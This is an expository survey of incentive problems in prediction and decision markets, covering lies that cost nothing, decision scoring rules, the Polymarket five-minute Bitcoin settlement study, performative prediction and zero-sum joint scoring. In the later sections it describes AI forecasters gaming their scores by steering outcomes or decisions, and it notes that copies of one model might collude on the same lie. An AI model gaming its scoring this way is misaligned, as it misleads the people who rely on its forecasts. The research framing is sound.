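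### A lie that costs nothing

Suppose A's price is 0.50, but one trader knows that A would succeed with probability 0.70. B's price is 0.80, which is correct. The trader makes the last trades before the market closes, and b = 100.

If the trader honestly raises A to 0.70 and leaves B alone, the company builds B and cancels the trade in market A. The trader earns nothing for improving the forecast. But the trader could also push B down to 0.69. Then A has the higher price, the company builds A, and the trader expects to earn

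100 × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)] = 8.2 dollars

or about 0.082b. In an ordinary market, moving B from 0.80 to 0.69 would cost the trader 3.1 dollars on average. Here it costs nothing, because the false price leads the company to cancel the trade that created it. The company is left with a 70 per cent chance of success instead of 80.

Barring this trader from market B would not help, because the trader could instead raise A to 0.81. That is above the true value and cuts the expected profit to 4.7 dollars, but an honest report would earn nothing.

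*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) uses similar numbers in an example where a manager hires one of two software developers. The trader has no inherent preference between the developers. But only the market on the person hired pays out, so the trader wants the manager to hire whichever developer the trader has more new information about.

That information may even be bad news. In the 2014 paper, a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but the last trader believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company rightly picks wind and the trader earns nothing. The trader can instead report 1/3 for solar and push wind even lower, so that the company invests in solar and the trader profits from having lowered solar's forecast. In an LMSR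 with b = 100, the expected profit would be 23.1 dollars.

A trader who lies takes a risk unless they trade last. In the example with A and B, someone who knows the truth about B could earn 3.1 dollars on average by restoring its price to 0.80. The company would then build B, and the first trader would lose 3.1 dollars on average. The lie is still profitable unless the chance of such a correction exceeds about 73 per cent.

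### Why another scoring rule does not help

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest reporting the only best strategy in a decision market that uses the max rule. The result applies even to myopic traders. In 2011, Chen and colleagues extended it to every decision rule that can give some action a probability of zero.

The proof compares two traders who agree about every action except one, which the company is certain not to take at the final prices. Nobody will observe what that action would have led to, so the two traders expect the same payment from any given report. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

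It is easier to design a payment for a single adviser. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe one that Othman and Sandholm devised for the max rule. An adviser who reports a probability r that the chosen action will succeed receives 2r − r² if it does and −r² if it doesn't. An honest adviser who believes the probability is p expects to receive p², which is higher for actions more likely to succeed. In the example, the adviser expects 0.64 if the company builds B and at most 0.49 if it builds A. The adviser has no strict incentive to be accurate about the rejected action, but the company makes the right choice.

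This scheme fails in a market because a market scoring rule subtracts the score of the previous price. B's previous price was already correct, so the trader earns nothing if the company builds B. A's previous price of 0.50 has an expected score of 0.45, so the trader expects to gain 0.04 if the company builds A.

The problem still affects new designs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes a project to build an LMSR that would help groups reason and make decisions, but reports that it has no principled way to make the decisions.

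### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues' 2011 paper also offers a remedy. The company chooses by a lottery in which every action has some chance, and it divides each payment by the chosen action's probability in that lottery. A payment formula that takes these probabilities into account is called a decision scoring rule.

Let φₐ be the probability of action a in the lottery, and let Gₐ be what a trader would expect to earn from market a if the company were certain to take that action. The trader's expected profit is then

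Σ φₐ × (1/φₐ) × Gₐ = Σ Gₐ

Because the probabilities cancel, the trader's expected profit is the same as in a set of ordinary markets, one for each action, that all pay out. The trader therefore cannot raise that profit by influencing the decision.

The table gives the trader's expected profit in dollars if the company in the example chooses the product with the higher price 95 per cent of the time and the other product 5 per cent.

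| Final prices of A and B | Max rule | Lottery, ordinary payments | Lottery, scaled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.80 (honest) | 0 | +0.4 | +8.2 |
| 0.70 and 0.69 | +8.2 | +7.7 | +5.2 |
| 0.81 and 0.80 | +4.7 | +4.5 | +4.7 |

The lottery alone hardly changes the incentive to lie. With scaled payments, the honest trade in market A counts only 5 per cent of the time, but at 20 times the stakes, so it is still worth its full 8.2 dollars on average. Pushing B down to 0.69 still costs 3.1 dollars.

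Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being marked, and must give more weight to those with a smaller chance.

Under the lottery, the company sometimes takes the worse action, so with honest prices its chance of success is 79.5 per cent instead of 80. If success is worth a million dollars, the lottery costs the company 5,000 dollars on average, while the lie under the max rule costs it 100,000.

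Scaling also makes individual payments much larger. If the company builds A after an honest trade, the trader gains 673 dollars if A succeeds and loses 1,022 if it fails, compared with 34 and 51 in an ordinary market. For a market that opens at 0.50, the most the operator can lose rises from 69 dollars to 1,386 if the action had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, and to 6,931 if it had a 1 per cent chance. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit if the decision rule lets an action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that any smooth payment formula that makes an honest report the only best one must scale payments in this way, so switching formulas would not avoid the trade-off.

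An operator with a fixed budget can set the probabilities after trading ends. Each action's minimum probability is the most the operator could owe on it before scaling, divided by the budget. The remaining probability goes to the favourite. If both markets open at 0.50 and close at 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, the operator could owe 33.6 dollars on A and 47.0 on B. With a budget of 1,000 dollars, it could build A as little as 3.4 per cent of the time. Traders don't need to know these probabilities in advance if they trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the operator will scale payments to match the probabilities.

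That trust may be hard to earn. Once the market has shown that A is worse, a manager has a strong reason to skip the lottery and build B, and Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to follow the lottery is not credible. If traders expect the manager to skip it, they gain nothing from trading honestly in market A. A company could make a more believable promise by letting software run the lottery and carry out the result, but few business decisions allow this.

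The remedy also makes honesty the best strategy only for myopic traders. Those who will trade again may still withhold information or bluff, as in any other market. Chen and colleagues point out that if signals about one action carry no information about the others, a decision market with scaled payments is equivalent to a set of separate prediction markets. Results such as Ostrovsky's theorem then still apply. But one signal often bears on several actions, as when news of a recession affects the prospects of both products. It remains an open question when prices in such a market come to reflect everything the traders know.

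### Shares, recommendations and proxies

Traders may prefer buying shares to entering forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that the operator can sell ordinary LMSR shares in every market if each winning share in the chosen action's market pays one dollar divided by the probability of choosing that action. Shares in the other markets pay nothing, and the operator doesn't refund them.

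To raise A from 0.50 to 0.70, the trader in the example buys 84.7 shares for 51.1 dollars. If the company builds A and it succeeds, each share pays 20 dollars and the trader gains 1,644 dollars. Otherwise the trader loses the 51.1 dollars. The expected profit is still 8.2 dollars, and the trader no longer has to show that they could cover a loss of 1,022 dollars. But the trader now loses money 96.5 per cent of the time, which would discourage anyone who dislikes risk. The operator may also have to make large payments. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance scheme that passes the operator's risk to a third party.

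The company can avoid the lottery by giving one expert a share of the profit and asking which action to take. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can follow the advice. Chen and colleagues prove that some payment formula of this kind exists for any company that maximises expected value. However, the method works with only one expert, and they leave open how to combine several experts' advice and credit each of them.

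A company that pays for recommendations also learns less about what will happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the company can reward an expert for accurately estimating the recommended action's expected value, but not for accurately predicting anything else about the outcome. Otherwise, the expert would favour actions with predictable results. In the paper's example, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to turn out badly. An expert paid according to a quadratic score for forecasting the outcome would recommend the bad action, because its result is easier to forecast.

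Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment that rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next share would cost more than it is worth, which reveals the project's expected value. With some changes, the method also works for several experts, but the company must not let them bet against the project by selling short, because a short seller gains from a bad decision. An expert who owns no shares and thinks the price is too high therefore cannot profit from that belief.

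*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery without limiting the company to one expert. The company has a private signal about one of the actions, and it pays traders for forecasting that signal instead of the outcome. The traders' payments then don't depend on the company's decision, so it can always choose the action that looks best. A company without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profit, or from two people whose reports it checks against each other.

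This method's weakness is that a noisy signal is a poor substitute for the outcome. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two-thirds of the time, so a trader who knew for certain that an action would succeed could forecast a favourable signal with a probability of only 2/3. Information that raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70 would raise the probability of a favourable signal only from 0.50 to 0.57. With b = 100, that forecast would earn 0.89 dollars on average instead of 8.2, so the company would need a much larger b to give traders the same incentive. The method also fails if whoever supplies the signal colludes with the traders.

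### Traders who care which action wins

The trader in the example did not care which product the company built. A trader who wants it to build A has an outside incentive, and scaling the payments does not remove it. In the lottery, once A's price is 0.70, pushing B's price down to 0.69 costs the trader 3.1 dollars on average and raises A's chance of being built from 5 to 95 per cent. The lie is profitable for any trader who would gain more than 3.41 dollars from the company building A instead of B.

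If the operator knows exactly how much a forecaster would gain from each decision, it can deduct that gain from the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is too likely, in which case the mayor will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's choice doesn't affect the weather, so the mayor can check the forecast either way. The mayor chooses any proper scoring rule and pays

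score of the forecast − forecaster's private gain from the decision

The deduction cancels the forecaster's private gain, so only the score remains and the forecaster has a reason to be honest. Boutilier calls this kind of payment a compensation rule.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 0.40, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.35, and a booking is worth 20 dollars to the forecaster. Under a logarithmic score with b = 100, reporting 0.41 lowers the forecaster's expected payment by only 76 cents. If the mayor deducts 20 dollars whenever the ceremony moves to the hall, the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. But if the mayor thinks the booking is worth only 15 dollars to the forecaster and deducts that amount, the forecaster still gains 5 dollars from a booking and will exaggerate whenever their true belief is between about 0.25 and 0.40.

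Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport in such cases and on how much this can harm the decision maker. These limits are tighter if the payment penalises errors most heavily near the point where the decision changes. In a market, the operator may also have to pay each trader more than it would pay a lone expert to persuade them to take part.

If the operator doesn't know the traders' private gains, no finite budget guarantees honest reports. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove this for decisions such as how much a city should spend on flood barriers. A simple quadratic payment shows why. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of a flood is q and reports r, and that a false report lowers the expected payment by β(r − q)², where β is the budget. The city spends ℓr dollars, and the expert privately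 gains C for every dollar it spends. The expert chooses r to maximise

Cℓr − β(r − q)²

and so exaggerates by Cℓ/(2β). For a small lie, the private gain is proportional to the size of the lie, but the penalty is proportional to its square. Some exaggeration is therefore always worthwhile, however large the budget.

For example, suppose ℓ is 10 million dollars, the budget is one million dollars, and the expert gains one cent for every dollar spent. The expert then overstates the risk by 5 percentage points, and the city overspends by 500,000 dollars.

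Wüthrich and colleagues show that no other payment formula can do much better in every case. If the city bases its spending on the average report of n experts, then for some beliefs its spending will be wrong by at least roughly

(γ/β) × ℓ²/n

where γ is the total size of the experts' private gains per dollar spent. They also design a payment formula that comes close to this limit, by concentrating the rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. The city can reduce the error by increasing the budget, making its spending less sensitive to the forecasts, or consulting more experts. But more experts help only if their private gains don't grow at the same rate. With the quadratic payment, sharing the same budget and the same total private gain among ten experts would cut the overspending to 50,000 dollars. If each of the ten gained a full cent per dollar, it would remain at 500,000.

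If the private gain comes from a bribe, a large enough budget can stop the manipulation completely, because a rational briber pays only if the bribe is profitable. In Wüthrich and colleagues' model, the briber promises the experts a share of all the money the city spends, not just the extra spending the bribe causes. Suppose a construction company earns 10 cents for every dollar spent, and the city would spend 3 million dollars if the experts were honest. With the quadratic payment, a budget above 1.67 million dollars makes it unprofitable to bribe a single expert, and with ten experts, 167,000 dollars is enough.

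Members of a group making a joint decision often have both private preferences and useful information. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, study a group that must choose a project that also affects outsiders, for instance through pollution. A member might give a false forecast to help a favourite project, or vote for a project they don't want because their forecast would earn the most if it were chosen.

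Monroe and Waggoner's method begins with a prediction market, or a similar betting scheme, on how each project would affect outsiders. Members then buy votes for and against the projects, at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. The system adds simulated voters to represent the forecast effects on outsiders. It then chooses a project by a lottery that favours projects with more votes but gives every project some chance. The lottery lets the system divide forecasting rewards by the chosen project's probability, so members can't raise their expected forecasting rewards by voting dishonestly.

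The method limits the harm from dishonesty, though it doesn't make everyone completely honest. Larger payments in the forecasting stage make false forecasts more expensive, so large enough payments keep the forecasts close to the truth. The money that members spend on votes can cover part of these payments. With two projects, the group loses at most a share on the order of T^(−2/5) of the best possible total benefit, where T is the total benefit of the best project divided by the largest benefit that any one member could get from a project. If T becomes 32 times larger, this limit falls to a quarter.

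The method requires some information about how much members value the projects, and the organiser must later measure how the chosen project affected outsiders. The guarantee is strong only when no member has a large stake compared with the total benefit, so it offers little protection when one trader stands to gain most of a project's value.

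## What if traders or forecasts can change the event?

An engineer who has bet on a late product launch can win the bet by working slowly. Suppose the engineer honestly lowers the probability of an on-time launch from 0.75 to 0.50 in an LMSR with b = 100. The engineer then gains 69.3 dollars if the launch is late and loses 40.5 dollars if it is on time. Even an honest trade therefore gives the engineer a reason to delay the project, since a late launch leaves them about 110 dollars better off than an on-time one.

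A forecast can also change the event even if nobody acts to win a bet. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts. The engineer's case calls for a remedy that makes interference unprofitable, but such a remedy doesn't settle what an honest forecast is when publishing it can change the outcome, as in the newspaper's case.

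### Traders who also vote

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies a market on a vote by two people. Alice and Bob each have a signal, 0 or 1, and each will cast a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth 0, 0.50 or 1. The price opens at 0.50. Alice trades first, Bob may or may not trade after her, and then both vote at the same time. Alice cares only about her market profit, and so does Bob if he has traded. If he hasn't, he votes according to his signal.

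Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule and pays 100 dollars times the reduction in squared error. Once Alice has raised the price above 0.50, it is best for her to vote 1 whatever Bob does. Bob then has a choice. If Alice's price is r, he can vote 1 and move the price to 1, which earns him 100(1 − r)². Or he can vote 0 and move the price to 0.50, which earns him 100(r − 0.50)². The two are equal at r = 0.75. Below that price he votes with Alice, and above it he votes against her and profits from her mistake. If she lowers the price instead, the threshold is 0.25. (The logarithmic rule puts the thresholds at 0.80 and 0.20.)

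This leads to two kinds of equilibrium. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Bob's signal is 1. If Bob is certain to trade, she sets the price at exactly 0.75, which leaves him just enough profit to make voting 1 worthwhile. Both vote 1, and Bob moves the price to 1. Alice earns $18.75 and Bob earns $6.25. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never communicate.

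If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice instead sets a price that reflects both expected votes. With a 4 per cent chance that he will trade, she sets the price at 0.86. Her own vote contributes 0.50, and Bob's expected vote contributes 0.36, allowing for the chance that he trades and votes 0. The two strategies are equally profitable when Bob has about a 4.6 per cent chance of trading, and Alice chooses the collusive price whenever his chance is higher.

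When Bob trades, the closing price always matches the result because he chooses his vote and his price together. The market therefore looks accurate, even though Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows. The collusive price also hides Alice's signal, since it reveals only which signal she thinks Bob is more likely to have. Chakraborty and Das modeled two voters to study the worst case, and their model does not describe large elections, where one vote hardly matters.

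### Costs and payments that discourage interference

Voting costs nothing in that model. Suppose voting against his signal would cost Bob c dollars, perhaps by damaging his reputation. He earns 100(0.75 − r) dollars more in the market by voting with Alice than by voting against her. To be sure of his vote, she must therefore lower her price r by one cent for every dollar of c. If c is 25 dollars or more, no price above 0.50 is low enough.

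Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, reach a similar conclusion about work. Two employees trade on whether their project will succeed, and each decides in every round whether to work hard. If hard work is more burdensome than slacking, or brings a net reward, and the difference stays within a certain range, both employees report honestly and work exactly as they would have without the market. If there is no difference, they may slack off and misreport. Di and colleagues prove this for the quadratic rule in markets of two and four rounds, assuming that each employee interprets the other's last price as that of a myopic trader. Within that range, the market doesn't make anyone work harder, so employees who find hard work too burdensome will still slack off, and their honest forecasts will reflect it.

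An operator can also change the payments. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe all the proper scoring rules that never reward an action harmful to the operator. One example is the payment for a single adviser from the last section. An adviser who reports a probability r of success receives 2r more if the project succeeds than if it fails, and so never gains from sabotage.

A market scoring rule loses this protection because it subtracts the score of the previous forecast. Under the same formula, a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.75 to 0.50 receives 0.5 more for failure than for success. Paying each forecaster a full score would restore the protection, but the operator would then pay for every forecast instead of only for the overall improvement. According to Shi and colleagues, protecting against harmful actions by n forecasters unavoidably multiplies the operator's payments, in the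 worst case, by a factor proportional to n.

### The five-minute Bitcoin contracts

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. The price that decides the result comes from an outside service that combines prices from many exchanges, but anyone can move that price by trading Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford University and Singapore Management University, found strong signs that traders did so.

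In the median five-minute window, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands, while 3.15 million dollars of Bitcoin traded on Binance, the largest exchange. Bitcoin's median move over a window was only 0.066 per cent, so a manipulator can push the price across the threshold with a burst of buying or selling in the last few seconds, without having to outweigh the whole window's trading.

Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading after the launch with a period in 2025 before any such contracts existed. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 per cent relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move that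 reflected real news would have lasted.

They then selected the tenth of windows with the most lopsided trading in the last ten seconds, relative to each window's typical level. The table shows how often the less likely side won when that trading favoured it. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket changed the settlement rule in August.

| Price of the favoured side | Ordinary windows, Feb–Apr | Pushed windows, Feb–Apr | Ordinary windows, Aug–Oct | Pushed windows, Aug–Oct |
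|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

Sides priced at a 90 per cent or higher chance of winning lost about a third of the time when a late push went against them. The pushes therefore decided outcomes, but they may not have been meant to, because a large order moves the price whatever its motive. The most plausible innocent explanation is that firms selling the contracts were trading Bitcoin to offset their risk. Dai and colleagues give two reasons to reject it. When one side is nearly certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so there is almost nothing to offset. The firms' positions also built up throughout the window, while the Bitcoin trading came in a burst at the end.

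The estimate of who profited is less certain. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the pushed windows and made at least 2,000 dollars in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified, and together they made 8.2 million dollars in those windows. Other traders, mostly retail customers, lost 7.6 million, and market makers lost the rest. But the definition guarantees that the labelled wallets made money, and it will have included some lucky traders. The same wallets roughly broke even in ordinary windows, which is consistent with either manipulation without other trading skill or luck. The 8.2 million total also leaves out fees and whatever the wallets' owners spent on moving Bitcoin's price.

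The paper's model suggests that ordinary buyers lose even when nobody manipulates the Bitcoin price. Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase comes from a manipulator, so they raise their price less in response. A genuine late recovery is then less likely to lift the price back above the contract's threshold. In one example, a buyer pays 0.50 for a contract that wins only 47 per cent of the time. In Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators can aid accuracy, better-informed traders correct the contract's price. They cannot fix the problem that way here, because the contract pays according to the Bitcoin price that the manipulator has moved.

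Dai and colleagues propose a longer window or an averaged settlement price. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts settled the same way, but trading in their last ten seconds rose by only about 7 per cent, with no reversal afterwards. In a longer window, Bitcoin's price has usually moved too far from its starting point for one push to change the outcome.

Polymarket adopted averaging after the press reported the paper's first version. Since 14 August 2026, the five-minute contract has settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counts for only a sixth as much. Late pushes declined, and the table shows that those that remained stopped changing results. Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators were spreading their trades over the whole minute instead. The decline is also good evidence that the earlier pushes were meant to influence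 settlement, since traders without that motive would have had no reason to cut back when the rule changed.

### Forecasts that come true because someone makes them

Let f(p) be the probability of an event after someone has publicly forecast p. A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p. Only a self-fulfilling forecast can be honest, because any other is wrong once it is public.

More than one forecast may be accurate once announced. Suppose that announcing 0.5 would make the event's probability 0.5, and announcing 0.9 would make it 0.9. Both forecasts would be honest, but the expected logarithmic score is −0.693 for the first and −0.325 for the second, so a forecaster scored by this rule should announce 0.9. Under the usual proper scoring rules, honest forecasts score better on average when the event is more predictable, so a forecaster who can affect the event is rewarded for making it more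 predictable.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scores can reward such manipulation in Yes/No forecasts and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in the paper's model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more general analysis. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the probability of a run becomes

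f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table adds two others and gives the expected logarithmic scores.

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.302 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.252 |

The best announcement is about 0.97. It makes a run very likely when a forecast of 0.10 would have kept the bank fairly safe, and it isn't even accurate. Exaggeration pays because a small error costs very little, as in an ordinary market, while the change it causes in the event raises the score by more. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast of a Yes/No event, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

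p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, the amount by which the true probability moves for each unit change in the forecast. If the influence is 0.2 and the only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.70, the forecaster should announce 0.77, and the true probability will be 0.71.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such errors are typical. For any strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only self-fulfilling forecast isn't the best one to announce. If f is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and the quadratic rule, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

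For a Yes/No event, the operator can make the error as small as it likes if it knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. The error depends on the ratio between how fast an honest forecast's expected score rises with the probability and how sharply that score curves. An exponential score can keep this ratio small everywhere, but the stakes then vary enormously. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on accuracy near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

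Markets fare better if no trader has much influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader's weight is small, the equilibrium price is close to a self-fulfilling forecast, because each trader treats the event's probability as given. But the last trader in an LMSR market can have a large influence. Unlike a lone forecaster, that trader is paid the new price's score minus the old price's score, and so can profit from changing the event's probability in either direction. For example, if 0.5 and 0.9 are both self-fulfilling and b = 100, the last trader expects to earn 36.8 dollars by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9, and 51.1 dollars by moving it from 0.9 to 0.5.

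A developer can also train an AI forecaster to treat the probability as given. The program makes a forecast, observes the resulting probability, adopts that as its next forecast, and repeats. In the bank example, this process ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above. The final forecast is honest, and the program hasn't steered toward it for a better score, but the bank's fate depends on the first forecast.

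### Making forecasters compete

Many forecasts affect the event only through somebody's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, so no forecast can match the risk that results from it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which means these patients don't get the extra care.

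The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But it would then face the decision-market problem from the last section. Death without extra care is more predictable than survival with it, so the forecaster would claim that care raises the risk of death above 90 per cent. The hospital would withhold care, so nobody would find out that the claim was false.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and give each of them

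own score − average score of the others

on the action that the hospital takes. These payments add up to zero. An easily predictable outcome no longer benefits anyone, because it raises the rivals' scores too. For each action, the hospital looks only at the most favourable forecast, and it takes the action that looks best.

Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth. A forecaster strictly loses by misreporting on the action taken and gains nothing by misreporting on the others. The proof starts from the fact that everyone expects to score zero in equilibrium, so a set of reports can't be an equilibrium if some forecaster could expect to score above zero by changing its report. If somebody exaggerated the benefits of the chosen action, a rival could do so by reporting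 the truth about it without changing the decision. If somebody understated the benefits of the best action, a rival could report the truth, get that action chosen, and also score above zero.

Suppose two forecasters in the hospital example both claim a 95 per cent risk of death with extra care. If one switches to the true 20 per cent, the hospital provides the care. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.50 and the other expects −2.41, a difference of 1.9. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can give the guarantee.

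The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. In the earlier example, a company chooses between products A and B, which have success probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. Suppose one forecaster knows both figures, but the other thinks A's is 0.50. If the informed forecaster is honest, the company builds B and both score zero. If the informed forecaster reports 0.81 for A, the company builds A, and that forecaster expects to beat the rival by 0.047. With b = 100, that is 4.7 dollars, the same profit as the lie made in the decision market. Under zero-sum scoring, forecasters no longer gain by steering the decision toward predictable outcomes, but they can still gain by steering it toward actions they know more about than their rivals do.

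The theorem also assumes that each forecaster takes the others' reports as fixed, which rules out collusion. Two forecasters who tell the same lie both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Either could gain by breaking the agreement, so it would last only if they could punish a defector or had an outside incentive to keep lying. Two copies of one AI model would have the same knowledge, but they might also be more likely to tell the same lie.

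Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training process let models improve their scores by influencing the decision. Models trained on ordinary scores learned to do this. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on zero-sum scores kept improving on both measures.

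Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from one model with different parts of its network randomly switched off, and this version worked better than removing the reward for influencing the decision. The random switching makes the two forecasts disagree, but both forecasters have seen the same evidence, so the experiment doesn't test the case of products A and B.

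## What have experiments with human traders found?

In a laboratory market, the experimenter gives traders their signals and so knows what each had reason to believe. The experimenter can therefore detect withholding and bluffing, which on an exchange look much like caution or a shortage of cash. Some experimenters also recruit people who only observe the price, to test how a distorted price affects their decisions.

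### Waiting and bluffing in the laboratory

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory of timing in laboratory markets that used a market scoring rule. They varied how they distributed information among the traders, and whether traders took turns in a fixed order or could trade at any time. Participants entered probabilities in some markets and bought and sold shares in others. The choice between these two formats had no significant effect, as one would expect, because they are mathematically equivalent.

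According to the theory, traders with complementary signals should hold back until others have revealed theirs. In the markets with a fixed order, participants delayed their trades more when signals were complementary, and the price took longer to reflect what they knew. A general reluctance to trade would not explain this difference, because it would have caused delays regardless of the type of signal.

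Jian and Sami found no evidence for the prediction that participants would bluff more when signals were complementary. Sami's theoretical work with Stanko Dimitrov had suggested that bluffing might be common. "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable," Sami said in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*.

Gao and colleagues later proved that silence is the best opening when signals are independent. Participants who delayed without bluffing acted roughly in line with this result, which makes their behavior less surprising. They may not have worked out the strategy, however. Silence is also the simplest option and carries no immediate risk of loss.

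When participants could trade at any time, as in most real markets, the theory's predictions failed and the markets were also less accurate. In these markets, Alice can't be sure that Bob will trade at all or that she will get to trade after him, so waiting is risky.

### Paying people to distort the price

In another line of experiments, some traders have an outside incentive. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, describe an early one by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in which traders exchanged a contract that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so their combined information was enough to work out the payment. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and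 allowed for it, so the manipulation had little effect.

Ryan Oprea and colleagues then added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether a contract would be worth 0 or 100. The experimenters chose one of these answers without regard to the truth, and manipulators earned more if more observers guessed it. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

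Deck and colleagues suspected that these manipulators had too little reason to try hard. The manipulators still bore their own trading losses, and because there were several of them, each would have preferred to let the others pay for a distortion that benefited them all.

Deck and colleagues therefore designed a market that favoured the manipulator. Eight traders each received a signal about whether a contract would pay 100 or 0, which was right two times in three, and then traded on an order book for three minutes. Thirty forecasters watched and divided 100 points between the two results, and were paid in a way that rewarded them for following their beliefs. In 16 of the 20 periods, an extra trader, the manipulator, knew the result and held a third of all the money. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid only according to how much the forecasters put on the wrong result,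 with 12.50 dollars if they put everything on it.

The table compares periods with and without an active manipulator. The periods without one include those from two other treatments that had no manipulators. The last two rows give the average number of standing offers to buy minus standing offers to sell.

| | No manipulator | Manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, contract worth 0 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
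| Average price, contract worth 100 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Trades per period | 16.1 | 25.6 |
| Excess of buy offers, contract worth 0 | −1.9 | −4.0 |
| Excess of buy offers, contract worth 100 | +1.8 | −1.9 |

Prices were too high for worthless contracts even without a manipulator, but they still carried information. In the two treatments without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the probability implied by all eight signals together were 0.69 and 0.59. In the treatment with manipulators, it was 0.02.

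Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier session did no better than guessing when manipulators were present. The ten novices did worse than guessing, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth. Following the price can't fully explain the novices' result, because forecasters who had been traders in the earlier session followed it even more closely. Only those who had been forecasters before tended to move against the price.

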